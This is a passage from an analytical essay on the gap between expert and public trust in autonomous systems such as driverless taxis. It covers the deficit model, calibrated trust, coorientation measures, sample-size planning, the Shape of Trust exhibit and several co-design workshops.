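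A survey late that summer would probably have found scientists more confident than farmers in the official forecast. Under the deficit model, this would have meant that the farmers needed more information, but the scientists had based the forecast on the wrong type of soil. Engineers whose confidence comes from tests on wide, dry American roads could make a similar mistake about narrow British roads in the rain.

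Many farmers also accused the scientists of conspiring with the government against hill farming, which the scientists' mistake does not prove. Some of the farmers' suspicion came from experience of the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where the authorities had concealed the extent of a serious fire in 1957. Wynne concludes that people judge information partly by how the institutions behind it have treated them. Something similar may apply to AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was that they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences, a concern that teaching people how neural networks work would not address.

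Critics have disputed how much the Cumbrian case proves. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, accepted that the official advice rested on a false model but questioned Wynne's view that both sides were defending their social identities. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans worry that removing the boundary between experts and the public leaves no grounds for limiting who takes part in technical decisions. The farmers were specialists in hill sheep, so their case is a good reason to consult people with relevant experience, such as taxi drivers or blind pedestrians, but a weaker reason to treat everyone's technical judgement as equal. Wynne (2008) replied that several of his critics had misread him, and asked whether such disputes are about expertise at all or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them.

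### Correcting a false belief is still worthwhile

Public education can be useful without being condescending, even if the critics of the deficit model are right. Some beliefs, such as the idea that radon contaminates a house permanently, are wrong and can hurt the people who hold them. Many of Inie's respondents expected a driver on a driverless night bus. They would be better off knowing that there wouldn't be one, even if it made them less willing to board.

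A correction is useful if it leads to a better decision, and it may raise or lower trust. A study should therefore score factual beliefs separately from trust. It should also check for new mistakes, because explanations can create them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one participant took an example about privacy to mean that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. The cards also did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health information, although the researchers had predicted that they would.

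### Moving the public towards experts

"Closing the gap" can mean that the public comes to agree with experts, that both groups' views move closer to the evidence, or that each group understands the other without necessarily agreeing. An event can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

Agreement is the easiest goal to measure but the hardest to defend. In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), who helped run two large public dialogues on self-driving vehicles, describe a common belief that raising awareness will lead to acceptance and then adoption. They object that this treats people as users rather than citizens. Besides choosing whether to take a self-driving taxi, as a user does, a citizen can ask whether taxis should have priority at the kerb, what happens to bus routes, and who decides. They also object that this belief presumes the technology is already well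 defined. If the vehicles and the rules for them are still changing, it isn't clear what people are supposed to accept.

Driverless vehicles make the objection especially strong, because developers have to test them among other people. Stilgoe, in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, describes developers as using the roads as their laboratories. Cyclists take part in these tests even if they never book a ride. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analysed what 6,750 people wrote about the vehicles in their own words and found that they mentioned safety concerns more often than safety hopes. Many also had their own ideas about how the technology should relate to other road users, and an acceptance score would have missed those ideas.

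Measuring acceptance is still useful, because a taxi company has good reason to find out whether people will ride, and a council whether residents will object. But by Stilgoe and Cohen's argument, a rise in acceptance can't prove that an event was good for the people who attended.

### Moving both groups towards the evidence

Calibrated trust is a standard that favours neither the public nor experts. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea to automation research in the 1980s and 1990s. That research found operators following computer advice that was plainly wrong and ignoring control systems that were right. Later work added "resolution", meaning how finely trust tracks differences in ability. A passenger with good resolution trusts a self-driving taxi more on a clear afternoon than in heavy snow,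 if it drives better in clear weather.

Suppose independent testers find that a taxi handles 85 out of 100 sudden hazards correctly. Before a workshop, experts guess 95 and the public guesses 60. Afterwards, experts guess 88 and the public guesses 80. The experts' error has fallen from 10 to 3 and the public's from 25 to 5, so both groups are better calibrated. The gap between them has also shrunk, from 35 to 8.

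If the testers' figure were 60 instead, the same change in guesses would narrow the gap by the same amount, but the workshop would have moved the public away from a correct answer. Without an independent figure, nobody could tell these two workshops apart.

Guesses like these measure beliefs about performance, which are only part of trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about a computer system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Two people can also agree that the taxi handles 85 hazards out of 100 and disagree about whether that is good enough. Trust in a company's honesty after a crash can't be checked on a test track. A team can compare that trust with the company's record of reporting incidents or paying compensation, but the comparison will involve more judgement. Mehrotra and colleagues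 found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, so researchers have to state in each study what evidence they are using as the standard.

The risk card experiment shows why the standard matters. Zhou and colleagues found that the cards reduced trust, and describe the cards as a possible corrective for excessive trust. But they did not measure how often the chatbots were right, so the experiment can't show whether trust ended up closer to the correct level.

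### Understanding without agreement

Coorientation is a way of comparing two groups by what each thinks and what each believes the other thinks. It grew out of the psychologist Theodore Newcomb's work. In *Coorientational Similarity Toward Procedural Aspects of Communication*, Russell (1972) applied it to 100 pairs of agricultural advisers and their supervisors, questioning the two members of each pair separately to measure agreement and accuracy independently.

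For driverless taxis, a team asks experts and members of the public two questions: how much they would trust the taxi, from 1 to 7, and what they think the average member of the other group would answer. Suppose experts average 6 and the public averages 4, but the public guesses that experts would say 7. After a workshop, nobody has changed their own answer, but the public now guesses 6.

| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
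|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Experts' trust and the public's trust | 2 points apart | 2 points apart |
| Perceived agreement | The public's trust and its guess about experts | 3 points apart | 2 points apart |
| Accuracy | The public's guess about experts and experts' actual trust | 1 point out | Exact |

The public learned from the workshop that experts have more reservations than it had thought, but a survey that measured only trust would show no effect.

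Experts' guesses about the public matter just as much. If experts guessed that the public would say 2, they would be 2 points too low and would see a gap of 4 instead of the real gap of 2. An engineer who believes that people are terrified of her product may spend her time reassuring them, when they would rather know who will take their call after an accident.

Researchers should calculate each person's accuracy before averaging. If the correct answer is 6, and half the public guesses 5 while the other half guesses 7, the average guess is exactly right even though everyone is off by a point. People can also guess the number correctly but have a poor understanding of the reasons behind it, so researchers should also ask them what they think the other group's reasons are and compare their answers with the reasons that group gave.

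Mutual understanding is a better goal for disagreements about values, such as how much privacy to give up for a cheaper ride, than for disagreements that a test could settle. If the taxis are dangerous, even perfect understanding between the two groups won't make anyone safer.

### A test that could show a change

To test whether an event changes trust, a team needs to measure attendees' trust before and after it, compare them with similar people who did not attend, include both experts and the public, and measure everyone again weeks or months later. The fairest way to form the comparison group is to recruit more people than the event can hold and choose at random who attends now and who waits, so that both groups contain people keen enough to sign up. The made-up scores below show what each part of the design contributes.

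| Average trust, 1 to 7 | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, attended | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Public, waiting | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Experts, attended | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Experts, waiting | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Trust rose by 0.8 points among members of the public who attended the event. It also rose by 0.2 points among those still waiting to attend, perhaps because of good news about the taxis or because answering the questions once had made them think. The event itself therefore raised trust by 0.6 points, but three months later its effect was only 0.2.

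By then the gap was 1.3 points among people who had attended and 1.8 among those who hadn't, so the event had narrowed it by half a point. More than half of the narrowing came from experts becoming less trusting. A team that surveyed only the public would have missed this and treated the experts' view as a fixed target. Wynne criticises scientific institutions for much the same habit of inviting the public into dialogue without examining their own assumptions.

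The study by Zhou and colleagues has some of these features. They published their hypotheses in advance and assigned people at random, which makes it likely that the cards caused the fall in trust. But they measured trust only in one session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. Their comparison group also skipped the card exercise. A group that read equally long cards on a neutral subject would have shown whether the cards' content mattered or just the time spent thinking about chatbots.

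The team should write down its main outcome before the event. Trust, perceived agreement, accuracy and factual beliefs can move in different directions, so a team that picks its measure of success afterwards will nearly always find one that improved.

### How many people the test needs

People's trust varies widely for reasons unrelated to the event, so a small study can easily mistake luck for an effect or miss a real one. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm (those who attend and those who wait) is:

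n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores around their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm if the event has no effect, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. With a standard deviation of 1.5 on a 7-point scale, detecting a half-point difference requires 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 ÷ 0.25, or about 142 people per arm.

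| Difference to detect (points out of 7) | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 142 |
| 0.25 | 566 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. With 18 people per arm, a study can reliably detect only a change of about 1.4 points, which is a large change to expect from one afternoon. The risk cards, a direct attempt to change people's minds, lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, which would be about 0.7 points on this scale. A study of this size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting that change.

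If such a study found a significant effect, it would probably overestimate its size. With so few people, the difference between the arms has to exceed about 1 point to be significant, so a true effect of 0.7 could reach significance only if the measured difference was larger than the true one. A non-significant result would be no more informative. If the people who attended scored 0.2 points higher than those who waited, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.8 to a rise of 1.2.

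Adjusting for scores from before the event can reduce the number of people needed. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the later scores, the number falls from 142 to about 91. Group discussion increases the number needed, because people at the same table influence each other and their answers are not fully independent. For tables of ten with a modest similarity within each table (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the team should multiply by 1 + (9 × 0.05) = 1.45, which raises 142 to about 206. It should also recruit extra people to make up for those who won't answer three months later.

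Testing whether the gap itself has changed is much harder because it means comparing the event's effect on the public with its effect on experts. Detecting a half-point change takes about 283 people in each of the four groups, including about 566 experts in total, and few projects could manage that. A more realistic plan is to run a full test on the public, measure whichever experts take part, and report the experts' results with their margin of error, without claiming to have measured the change in the gap precisely.

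### What a small study can establish

A workshop with 18 people can't show that it changed public trust, but it can answer questions that would be left out of a large survey. Wynne's interviews uncovered the farmers' memories of the 1957 fire and their objection to the fencing. A questionnaire about trust in scientists would have recorded low scores but not the reasons for them. One well-documented case can also disprove a general claim. The case of the Cumbrian farmers shows that people sometimes distrust experts for good reasons, though it doesn't show how often they do.

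Small groups are good for examining an idea from several sides, too. In *Trust Issues*, Amrute, Caplan and colleagues developed a set of essays from workshop discussions in groups of four to six. They argue that trust moves between people, institutions and technologies, as well as rising and falling. On this view, a passenger who stops trusting the taxi company and starts relying on a neighbour's advice about it has shifted their trust rather than lost it. The discussions can't show how many people do this, but they give a survey team a reason to ask whom people trust as well as how much.

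Small studies are also the cheapest way to find out that a question is misleading or an exhibit confusing. If five visitors all think the taxi has a hidden driver, that is reason enough to change the label. But a small study can't rule out an effect. Even if none of 18 participants becomes more trusting, as many as 15% of similar people could still do so.

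## The Shape of Trust project: from an expert workshop to a public exhibit

The "Trust Me? (I'm an Autonomous Machine)" project was a small exploratory study of trust and did not test whether an event changes people's trust. It ran from April 2021 to April 2022, according to Horizon's *Trust Me? (I’m an Autonomous Machine)*, and its organisers wanted technical communities and the public to create explanations of autonomous systems together. The team, mostly designers and computer scientists from Lancaster University and the University of Nottingham, first asked a group of experts about trust. They then developed the answers into a general concept and built an exhibit around it called The Shape of Trust, which they showed to the public in 2022.

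Designers call this approach research through design, in which designing something is the method of inquiry. A pollster can ask whether people trust driverless taxis and let them decide what "trust" means, but a designer building an exhibit about the same question must decide who runs the taxi, what goes wrong on the journey and what the two ends of each answer scale stand for. These decisions commit the team to a view of trust, and if the team cannot make one of them, that is also a finding. Other researchers can learn from such a project only if the team records its decisions and the reasons for them.

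### The expert workshop

Horizon's workshop report, written by Glenn McGarry of the University of Nottingham in December 2021, describes an online event of about three and a half hours. The participants talked over Zoom and worked on a shared digital whiteboard while Miriam Sturdee, a member of the research team, sketched the discussion. Three small groups drew "trust maps", diagrams of the main issues for a given system, the people and organisations involved, and the connections between them. The whole group then tried to distil the maps into "master narratives". The project used this term for a single account of trust that would unite expert and public views, but only experts contributed at this stage.

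According to the report, 22 experts took part: 16 from universities, five from industry and one from the media. Its list of participants has only 21 entries, and the missing one appears to be from a university. The report gives no criteria for who qualified as an expert. The list includes engineers, a professor of marketing, a policy researcher, three PhD students and a writer of on-screen text. The organisers put people from industry in every group because they wanted accounts of real systems, which they thought would mean more to the public than abstract discussion.

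McGarry quotes only eight of the participants, and doesn't say how many people agreed with each point or whether anyone else analysed the transcripts. The report's themes are therefore one researcher's reading of a conversation. They are useful as a list of topics to ask about, but they can't show how common any view is among experts.

### One trust map: the recommender

The most detailed case came from the chief technology officer of a company developing a recommender. The software helps people find a doctor, a mechanic or a pub by showing them their friends' opinions. Online marketplaces, lending sites and gig-work platforms can build it into their own services, so users may depend on a company whose name they never see. The table lists some of the relationships the officer described.

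| Who depends on whom | For what | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user on a friend | An honest and informed opinion | The friend recommends a mate who is a poor mechanic |
| The user on the recommender | Picking the right friends to ask about this service | The software misreads the situation and picks someone unsuitable |
| The friend on the recommender | Keeping personal details private | A recommendation reveals which doctor the friend sees |
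| The recommender's makers on reviewers | Truthful reports | People post fake reviews |
| A new business on the recommender | A chance to be seen | The software shows only businesses that a circle of friends already uses |

The officer called the principle behind the product "transitive trust": if you trust a friend's judgement of mechanics, and the friend trusts this mechanic, you will trust the mechanic too. Such a chain can be less reliable than any single step in it. Suppose the software picks a suitable friend 90% of the time, that friend's review is honest 90% of the time, and an honest review leads to a good mechanic 80% of the time. If these failures are unrelated, all three steps succeed only about 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65). A user who considered only how often honest reviews lead to good mechanics would expect 80%.

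The company's designers can strengthen one link at the expense of another. Encryption would help hide which friend uses which doctor, but the officer said it would make the system less efficient. To discourage fake reviews, the company accepts reviews only from people who have probably used the service, rewards reliable reviewers with tokens and penalises unreliable ones. The officer admitted that some loopholes would remain.

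The hardest question was who is responsible when a recommendation turns out badly. The officer first argued that the software leaves the decision to users, because it shows them that their friends trust a doctor but doesn't tell them to go to that doctor. The officer then called this a "bit cheap excuse", because the software has already selected which friends' opinions to show. A survey of users would therefore have to ask about the software, the friends and the doctor separately.

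### Trust depends on the context

The workshop's first theme was that no single model of trust fits every system. The technology officer described trust as the other side of risk, because people need it only where something could go wrong. The main dangers with the recommender are bad advice and a loss of privacy, while the danger with a drone is that it falls on someone.

A lecturer who works on drones divided trust in them into two parts: that the drone will do its job, and that it won't cause much damage if it fails. A very light drone might fail every week without hurting anyone, while a heavy one might fail once in ten years and kill someone. A questionnaire limited to whether a drone is "reliable" covers only the first part.

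Another participant cited research finding that people put more of the blame on humans when a person was supervising the machine. An operator might therefore have to answer in court for a part of the system that they didn't know was their responsibility. The same participant thought that the degree of autonomy would matter more for trust in a healthcare robot than in a house-cleaning robot.

Few people would dispute that trust depends on context, so the theme is useful only if it identifies which parts of the context matter. The workshop discussions suggested several: the kind of harm, how bad it could be, how the system fails and who has to answer for it. They don't show which matter most, because the groups discussed different systems and nobody varied one feature while keeping the rest the same.

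### Whether systems can trust people

The second theme is titled "Can autonomous systems trust us?" A drone has nothing at stake, so it can't trust anyone in the ordinary sense. The practical question for the experts was how far designers should let a system act on what people tell it.

One PhD student gave the example of a drone whose cameras miss a person its operator can see. The operator can then redirect the drone, which makes the whole system work better. The writer of on-screen text objected that this assumes the human knows best, although people often make bad decisions. The student described designs in which the software questions a doubtful instruction and gives its reasons before a decision is made. McGarry presents this as a negotiation that draws on the strengths of both human and machine. This account leaves open who has the final say if they still disagree, which would matter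 a great deal in an emergency.

Fake reviews and incomplete data raise the same question for the recommender. Its software gets information about users only from the websites that supply its data, so it may form a narrow picture of what they want. If it also learns to show people only what their own circle recommends, newcomers and members of minorities may struggle to find customers.

Surveys of the trust gap usually measure whether the public trusts a system, but seldom cover what its designers expect of the public. Those expectations can also affect trust. For example, a taxi company that expects passengers to damage its cars may film every journey, and a passenger who would have trusted the driving may object to the camera.

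### Transparency and explainability

The third theme was that people need to understand a system to trust it. The workshop report uses "transparency" for making a system's decisions understandable and "explainability" for explaining how the technology works inside. The participants' examples also differed in who received the explanation.

A designer discussed a heating system for a block of flats. Even if every flat got the same heating, someone in a cold corner would still feel worse off. The designer's group wanted the system to explain its decisions in simple language to the residents and the management company. They also suggested involving some residents in the design to learn what residents considered fair.

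The PhD student was working on drones that would restore mobile phone coverage after a disaster. At that stage they existed only in a simulation. The student's software explained the history of the drones' decisions to the people developing them rather than to anyone who would use the network. The contrast between the designer and the student resembles the one in the Swedish interviews about autonomous cars, where designers wanted to explain the car to its users and one engineer saw no need. One designer and one student are too few to confirm a pattern, but they show why survey writers who ask whether a system should be "transparent" ought to specify to whom.

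The drone lecturer raised a third kind of transparency. Many drones use their cameras only to navigate, and the software deletes each image after checking it for obstacles. The lecturer said that people don't believe this and suspect that someone keeps the footage or misuses it. Explaining how obstacle detection works wouldn't help them much, since a person watching a drone from the garden can't see whether it has deleted anything. They doubt the operator's honesty, so an independent inspection of the operator's records would be better evidence.

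### What the experts assumed about the public

The participants made several claims about the public, though no members of the public had been recruited to give their own views. The writer of on-screen text predicted that many people would choose a drone that delivered a parcel in an hour, even if it took all their data, over a person who needed 24 hours. The writer also said that people think about blame only after something goes wrong, such as a drone crashing into their car. The drone lecturer, by contrast, said the public worries about every camera overhead.

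Both could be right, because the customer gets a parcel in exchange for the data, while the neighbours get nothing for being filmed. The poll of Londoners partly supports the writer, since more people said they were likely to use a driverless taxi than would trust the companies with their personal data. A survey could test this directly by asking the same people to answer once as a customer and once as a neighbour. It could also compare their answers with experts' guesses, as coorientation requires.

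Another participant said that people refused to use New York's first automatic lifts until the lift operators went on strike and the alternative was climbing 50 storeys. The workshop report suggests that necessity could make autonomous systems seem normal in the same way. But these people had no good alternative, so their use of the lifts is weak evidence that they trusted them.

### "Two years maximum"

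The car industry rates automation on six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). One research associate at the workshop said that the most advanced autonomous systems had reached Level 4 and that Level 5 was "probably two years maximum away". The associate was talking about autonomous systems in general, but the prediction was wrong for cars, at least. Five years later, driverless taxis carry passengers, but only within the areas and conditions their operators have chosen, which makes them Level 4. A Level 5 car could drive wherever and whenever a human can, and no company offers one.

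The associate also described Level 4 as requiring some human oversight. On the car industry's scale, a Level 4 car doesn't need anyone ready to take over as long as it stays within its limits. It differs from Level 5 in where and when it can drive. Experts can therefore use the same technical term in different ways, so a survey that asks them about "full automation" has to define it.

By the associate's own account, people in industry were more cautious, saying that Level 5 was not there yet and that they would worry about it later. The associate criticised them for complacency and reasonably argued that the law was struggling to keep up, but the people in industry judged the timing better. That fits the sociologists' prediction that insiders are less certain about a technology. One forecast is weak evidence about experts in general, but it is a reason to check what experts say before presenting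 it to the public as the informed view.

### Trust as a Distributed Concern

The workshop produced an idea that Lindley, Green and colleagues (2023) named "Trust as a Distributed Concern" in *Towards a master narrative for trust in autonomous systems*. In this view, trust always involves complex relationships and several parties, and researchers in each academic discipline see it differently. The team represented the dimensions of trust as scales and stacked them in layers. A person's trust in a driverless taxi is then a set of positions, one on each layer, instead of a single score.

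Psychologists usually check statistically whether the parts of a trust questionnaire are distinct. The project's concept came from a discussion among experts, so two of its layers might measure the same thing. If everyone who trusted the car's driving also trusted the company with their data, one slider would be enough to measure both. The layers may well overlap without being identical, as trust and distrust did in the American study that scored them separately.

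Whether the concept is a master narrative is also debatable. Lindley and colleagues wanted a "singular and cohesive" account, but theirs is that trust has many dimensions, which vary by party and setting. An engineer and a passenger could both accept this and still disagree about whether to put driverless taxis on the road. Horizon acknowledges in its report that concerns can conflict, as privacy and efficiency did in the recommender. Layers can help people see where they disagree, but they don't give designers a way to decide which concern should come first.

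### The exhibit

The Shape of Trust gave visitors an interactive story about a journey in a driverless vehicle. They answered questions by moving sliders, and their answers built up a figure on the screen that represented their own "shape of trust". In *The Shape of Trust*, Lindley, Green and colleagues (2022) say the purpose was to understand the gap between experts' and "everyday peoples'" views, while working towards a master narrative that would unite them.

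The change of subject is a weakness. The workshop report's three practical cases were a recommender, drones and a heating system, and it says little about cars beyond the levels of automation. The workshop's first theme was that trust depends on the system and the setting, so the team had reason to doubt that concerns about drones and recommenders would carry over to a driverless journey. Some clearly do, such as privacy and responsibility for failures, but the workshop report may lack other concerns that matter for driverless cars. For example, a taxi driver might care most about losing work, which nobody quoted in the report mentions.

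Sliders make such omissions hard to discover because visitors can only respond to the team's questions, not point out that the team chose the wrong ones. Interviewers using the mental models method start with an open request for this reason. An exhibit could similarly end with a blank card on which visitors can write what the story left out.

The first showing was at the Ethical Dilemma Cafe, part of the Mozilla Festival, on 26 and 27 April 2022. Forrester (2022), in *Mozilla/BBC Ethical Dilemma Cafe Manchester*, describes how the organisers, who included his colleagues at the BBC's research department, took over a café in Manchester while it stayed open to its usual customers. Many regulars looked at the exhibits or joined a workshop, and the café's staff recommended things to see. The exhibit therefore reached some people who had come only for a coffee and might never have signed up for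 an event about technology.

The café was a poor place to measure trust. To get a drink, visitors scanned a code, signed in with their email or a social media account and answered a question, which became more personal with each drink. A screen on the bar displayed the answers. Occasionally the code led instead to a prank video, as a warning to be careful about what one scans. Someone who had just been through this might well give a driverless taxi company a lower score for handling data than they would have the day before.

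The team showed the exhibit again at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London in September 2022, according to Lancaster University's *Ethical Dilemma Cafe at Digital Design Weekender*. London Design Festival's *Digital Design Weekend 2022* (2022) advertised the museum's event as free and drop-in, with playful experiences about trust, bias and privacy. Visitors had chosen to attend, and many presumably came for the technology and design. Both audiences were members of the public, but neither was representative of the British public as a whole.

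### Worked example: two visitors

The invented answers below show what a shape of trust can add to an ordinary trust score. Each slider runs from 0 (no trust) to 10 (complete trust).

| Moment in the story | What the slider measures | Visitor A | Visitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car joins a busy road | Trust in the car's driving | 9 | 3 |
| The app asks to store the route | Trust in the company with personal data | 2 | 7 |
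| The car stops in a tunnel | Trust in the company's staff to help | 3 | 6 |
| A notice says the car has passed its inspection | Trust in the inspectors | 6 | 4 |
| Average | | 5 | 5 |

A questionnaire that averaged the answers would give both visitors a 5 and show no difference between them. On the individual sliders, they differ by 6, 5, 3 and 2 points, or 4 points on average. The company could do more for visitor A by deleting its journey records, and more for visitor B by publishing evidence of how well the car drives.

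If each answer sets the width of one layer, A's figure is wide at the top and narrow in the middle, while B's is narrow at the top and bulges in the middle. The outline also depends on the order of the layers. With A's answers in the order 9, 6, 3, 2, the figure would taper like a funnel, although A's trust would be the same. Researchers should therefore compare the numbers, though visitors can still enjoy the picture.

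Averaging can also hide differences within a group. The average shape for these two visitors would be 6, 4.5, 4.5 and 5, an almost straight-sided figure that resembles neither visitor's shape. Anyone using the exhibit to compare experts with the public would have to report how much the answers on each layer varied within each group, as well as the average.

### An "unachievable quest"

No published analysis of visitors' answers has been found, nor any measurement of their trust before and after they used the exhibit. Lancaster University's records of the exhibit and its museum showing give dates, places and the project's aim, but no visitor numbers or results. The 2023 article by Lindley and colleagues is based on the expert workshop. The best available account of the public's reaction is a remark by Forrester, one of the event's organisers, that The Shape of Trust was among several projects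 that attracted much interest. He called them "algorithm bias" projects, so even a sympathetic observer may have thought the exhibit was about something other than trust.

The project therefore provides no evidence on whether the exhibit narrowed the gap, in the sense of producing agreement, better-calibrated trust or mutual understanding. Visitors may have left with a clearer idea of what they trusted and why, but nobody seems to have recorded whether they did.

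The team later wrote that uniting the expert and public narratives, its original aim, had become an "unachievable quest", and it recast the project. Its findings had suggested this difficulty from the start. If trust varies with the system, the setting and the people involved, even 22 experts will not share one account of it, so there is no single expert narrative to unite with the public's. The team deserves credit for admitting that it could not meet its original aim, because a project with a public exhibit and a cheerful blog post could easily have passed for a success.

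The team replies to such criticism that research through design produces concepts for other people to reuse, and does not set out to test hypotheses. That is a fair description of the method, and the project should not be marked down for lacking a control group. But the usefulness of a concept can also be judged. Trust as a Distributed Concern would be useful if survey teams who adopted it found differences they had previously missed, or if it led engineers to change a design. A long list of separate questions about the car, the company and the regulator might work as well, and would be easier to analyse.

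An exhibit could also easily test the concept's prediction that if trust depends on context, changing the story should change people's answers. A museum could show a randomly chosen half of its visitors a journey home from work in daylight, and the other half the same journey alone at two in the morning. If answers about the company's staff fell sharply in the night-time version while answers about the car's driving stayed the same, that would support the idea of separate layers. If every answer fell by the same amount, a single trust score would be nearly as informative.

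## Design workshops with the public, alone and alongside experts

Visitors to The Shape of Trust could answer the designers' questions but had no say in choosing them. A design workshop gives people more influence, because they can argue with an engineer, redraw a route on a map or build a machine of their own. The organisers decide whether the public meets alone or with experts, whether people see a real prototype or an imagined future, and who sets the agenda, and each decision affects what people say about trust.

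### Co-design, probes and fiction

In co-design, designers and people with no design training work together on a product or service, ideally from first idea to completion. A questionnaire can show that a parent wouldn't send a child in a driverless car, but in co-design the parent also has to work out what would need to change. One parent at a Swedish workshop suggested a car that would collect children for floorball or scouts at set times and would not pick up adults.

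Design probes are objects or small tasks that designers give people to draw out details of their lives. The designers Bill Gaver, Tony Dunne and Elena Pacenti introduced them in 1999, and Broadley, in *Island Exports*, lists the postcards, maps, diaries and disposable cameras in their packs. A team studying driverless taxis might ask people to photograph places where they would hate to be dropped off at night, which could reveal worries the team had never thought to ask about. Boehner, Gaver and Boucher, in *Probes*, say the aim is to inspire new possibilities more than to record facts, and they welcome designers and participants interpreting things in their own ways. A survey researcher would call that unreliable, so probes are better for finding questions about trust than for answering them.

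Design fiction presents an imagined future as if it were ordinary life. Paul Coulton, one of the designers of The Shape of Trust, uses it to create fictional worlds in which new technologies have become mundane (Pilling, Akmal and colleagues, 2021, *Legible AI by Design*). A team could write a letter of complaint from a driverless taxi passenger in 2035 and ask people to draft the company's reply. Participants would have to decide who was at fault and what the company owed the passenger, details that a general question about trust in driverless taxis leaves vague.

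### Engineers and pensioners at the same event

An Ideas Café brings experts and the public together over coffee and cake. *Using the Ideas Café to Explore Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ulahannan, Cain and colleagues, 2019) describes one that 36 people attended at the Coventry Transport Museum in June 2017. They included nine retired people, six academics, five people who worked in engineering, five students and four people who worked in government. They sat at tables, each with a facilitator, and spent an hour discussing trust in the technology, privacy and the effects on society. The researchers had written fake newspaper articles to get people talking. Participants wrote their thoughts on sticky notes, and each table made its notes into a poster.

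On arrival, people stuck a marker on a five-metre line on the wall to answer the question "Do you think driverless cars are a good idea?" They did the same on a new line before leaving. Of the 28 pairs of markers compared, 15 showed a move in a favourable direction and 13 in an unfavourable one. The average change was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.56). Some people may have changed their minds, in opposite directions, but small shifts would be expected anyway because the line had no divisions to help people place a marker in the same spot twice.

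Ulahannan and colleagues admit that the question was leading. It also measured general attitude rather than trust. Participants later stood along a line on the floor to show their opinions and debated with people at the other end. This was mainly a chance for them to stretch their legs. The researchers did not record where anyone stood, but suggest taking a panoramic photograph next time.

The sticky notes were more informative because they described problems that engineers could miss when testing the car's driving. Older participants asked who would carry their luggage or guide a visually impaired passenger to a reception desk. One wrote that having no driver late at night was "not good for reassurance".

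The researchers concluded that the cars' effects on society and policy mattered most for trust, because that group had the most comments. But they included 9 comments about the car's brand and 5 about its servicing in that group, although both subjects came from the discussion of the technology. Moving these comments to the vehicle group changes the ranking of the groups.

| Group of concerns | Comments, as published | Comments, with brand and servicing moved |
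|---|---|---|
| Society and policy | 49 | 35 |
| Data and privacy | 45 | 45 |
| The vehicle and its interface | 37 | 51 |
| Inclusive design | 29 | 29 |

Neither grouping is obviously right, so the ranking is weak evidence about what matters most. The number of comments is also a poor guide to importance, because people may write ten notes about a subject they enjoy discussing and only one about the concern that would stop them from getting in.

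Mixed events are useful for research on the trust gap mainly because experts and the public discuss the same subject on the same day. Ulahannan and colleagues analysed everyone's comments together, so readers can't tell whether the engineers and the pensioners had different worries. Giving each group sticky notes of a different colour would have solved this.

Experts who meet without the public can only guess at its views. *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design* (Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) describes three workshops for 13 graduate students who design or develop AI. The workshops were meant to give a broader view of trust than laboratory experiments, which usually test one influence at a time on online workers who play the part of users. The students planned an AI system to help doctors and patients manage diabetes. One idea was that the doctor would not see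 all the patient's data but would get an alert if the patient stopped taking insulin. A student thought it "super nice" that patients would know they were being watched only when they were clearly unwell. Some patients might agree, but others might object to any monitoring. The students said that people with diabetes should have a say in the design.

### Neighbours imagine a shared pod

Raats, Lund and Brodersen (2024), in *Trust in autonomous vehicles*, worked with the public alone, holding seven online workshops for 22 people, aged 15 to 75, from the outskirts of Gothenburg in Sweden. The people in each group already knew each other, for example as neighbours or teammates. Participants first talked about how they got around, then looked at pictures of driverless vehicles and imagined having a small shared pod in their area. On a digital map, they marked good places for it to stop and roads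 it might find difficult. The researchers call these prompts probes, though they used them in a live discussion instead of giving people a pack to take home. The researchers mostly left it to participants to bring up trust.

Participants talked less about how well the pod would drive than about who else would be in it. One was used to dangerous traffic but dreaded being stuck in a small pod with a stranger who was drunk or tried to touch her. Another pointed out that on a bus you can get up and move. A group of teenagers said they sat near the bus driver because the driver could hear what a stranger was saying to them and throw the stranger off. Another participant thought a pod would probably be safer than a bus, because a bus driver might be drunk or fall asleep. A driverless pod removes both the danger a driver might pose and the help a driver could give, and participants disagreed about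 which mattered more.

The groups proposed ways to replace the driver's help, including identity checks, emergency buttons, fixed routes and cameras. One participant expected the company to routinely delete the camera footage unless the police needed it. People became more willing to overlook their doubts once they thought of specific benefits, such as not having to leave work early to drive their children to activities.

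Raats and colleagues conclude that trust depends on human relationships at least as much as on the technology. Their set-up made this conclusion more likely, because they asked groups of acquaintances to plan a shared service, which was bound to raise the question of whom to share it with. The comments from Coventry about luggage and late-night journeys support the conclusion, because nobody there had been told to imagine sharing a vehicle with strangers. Survey writers can still learn from the Swedish groups to state whether the passenger in a question is travelling alone.

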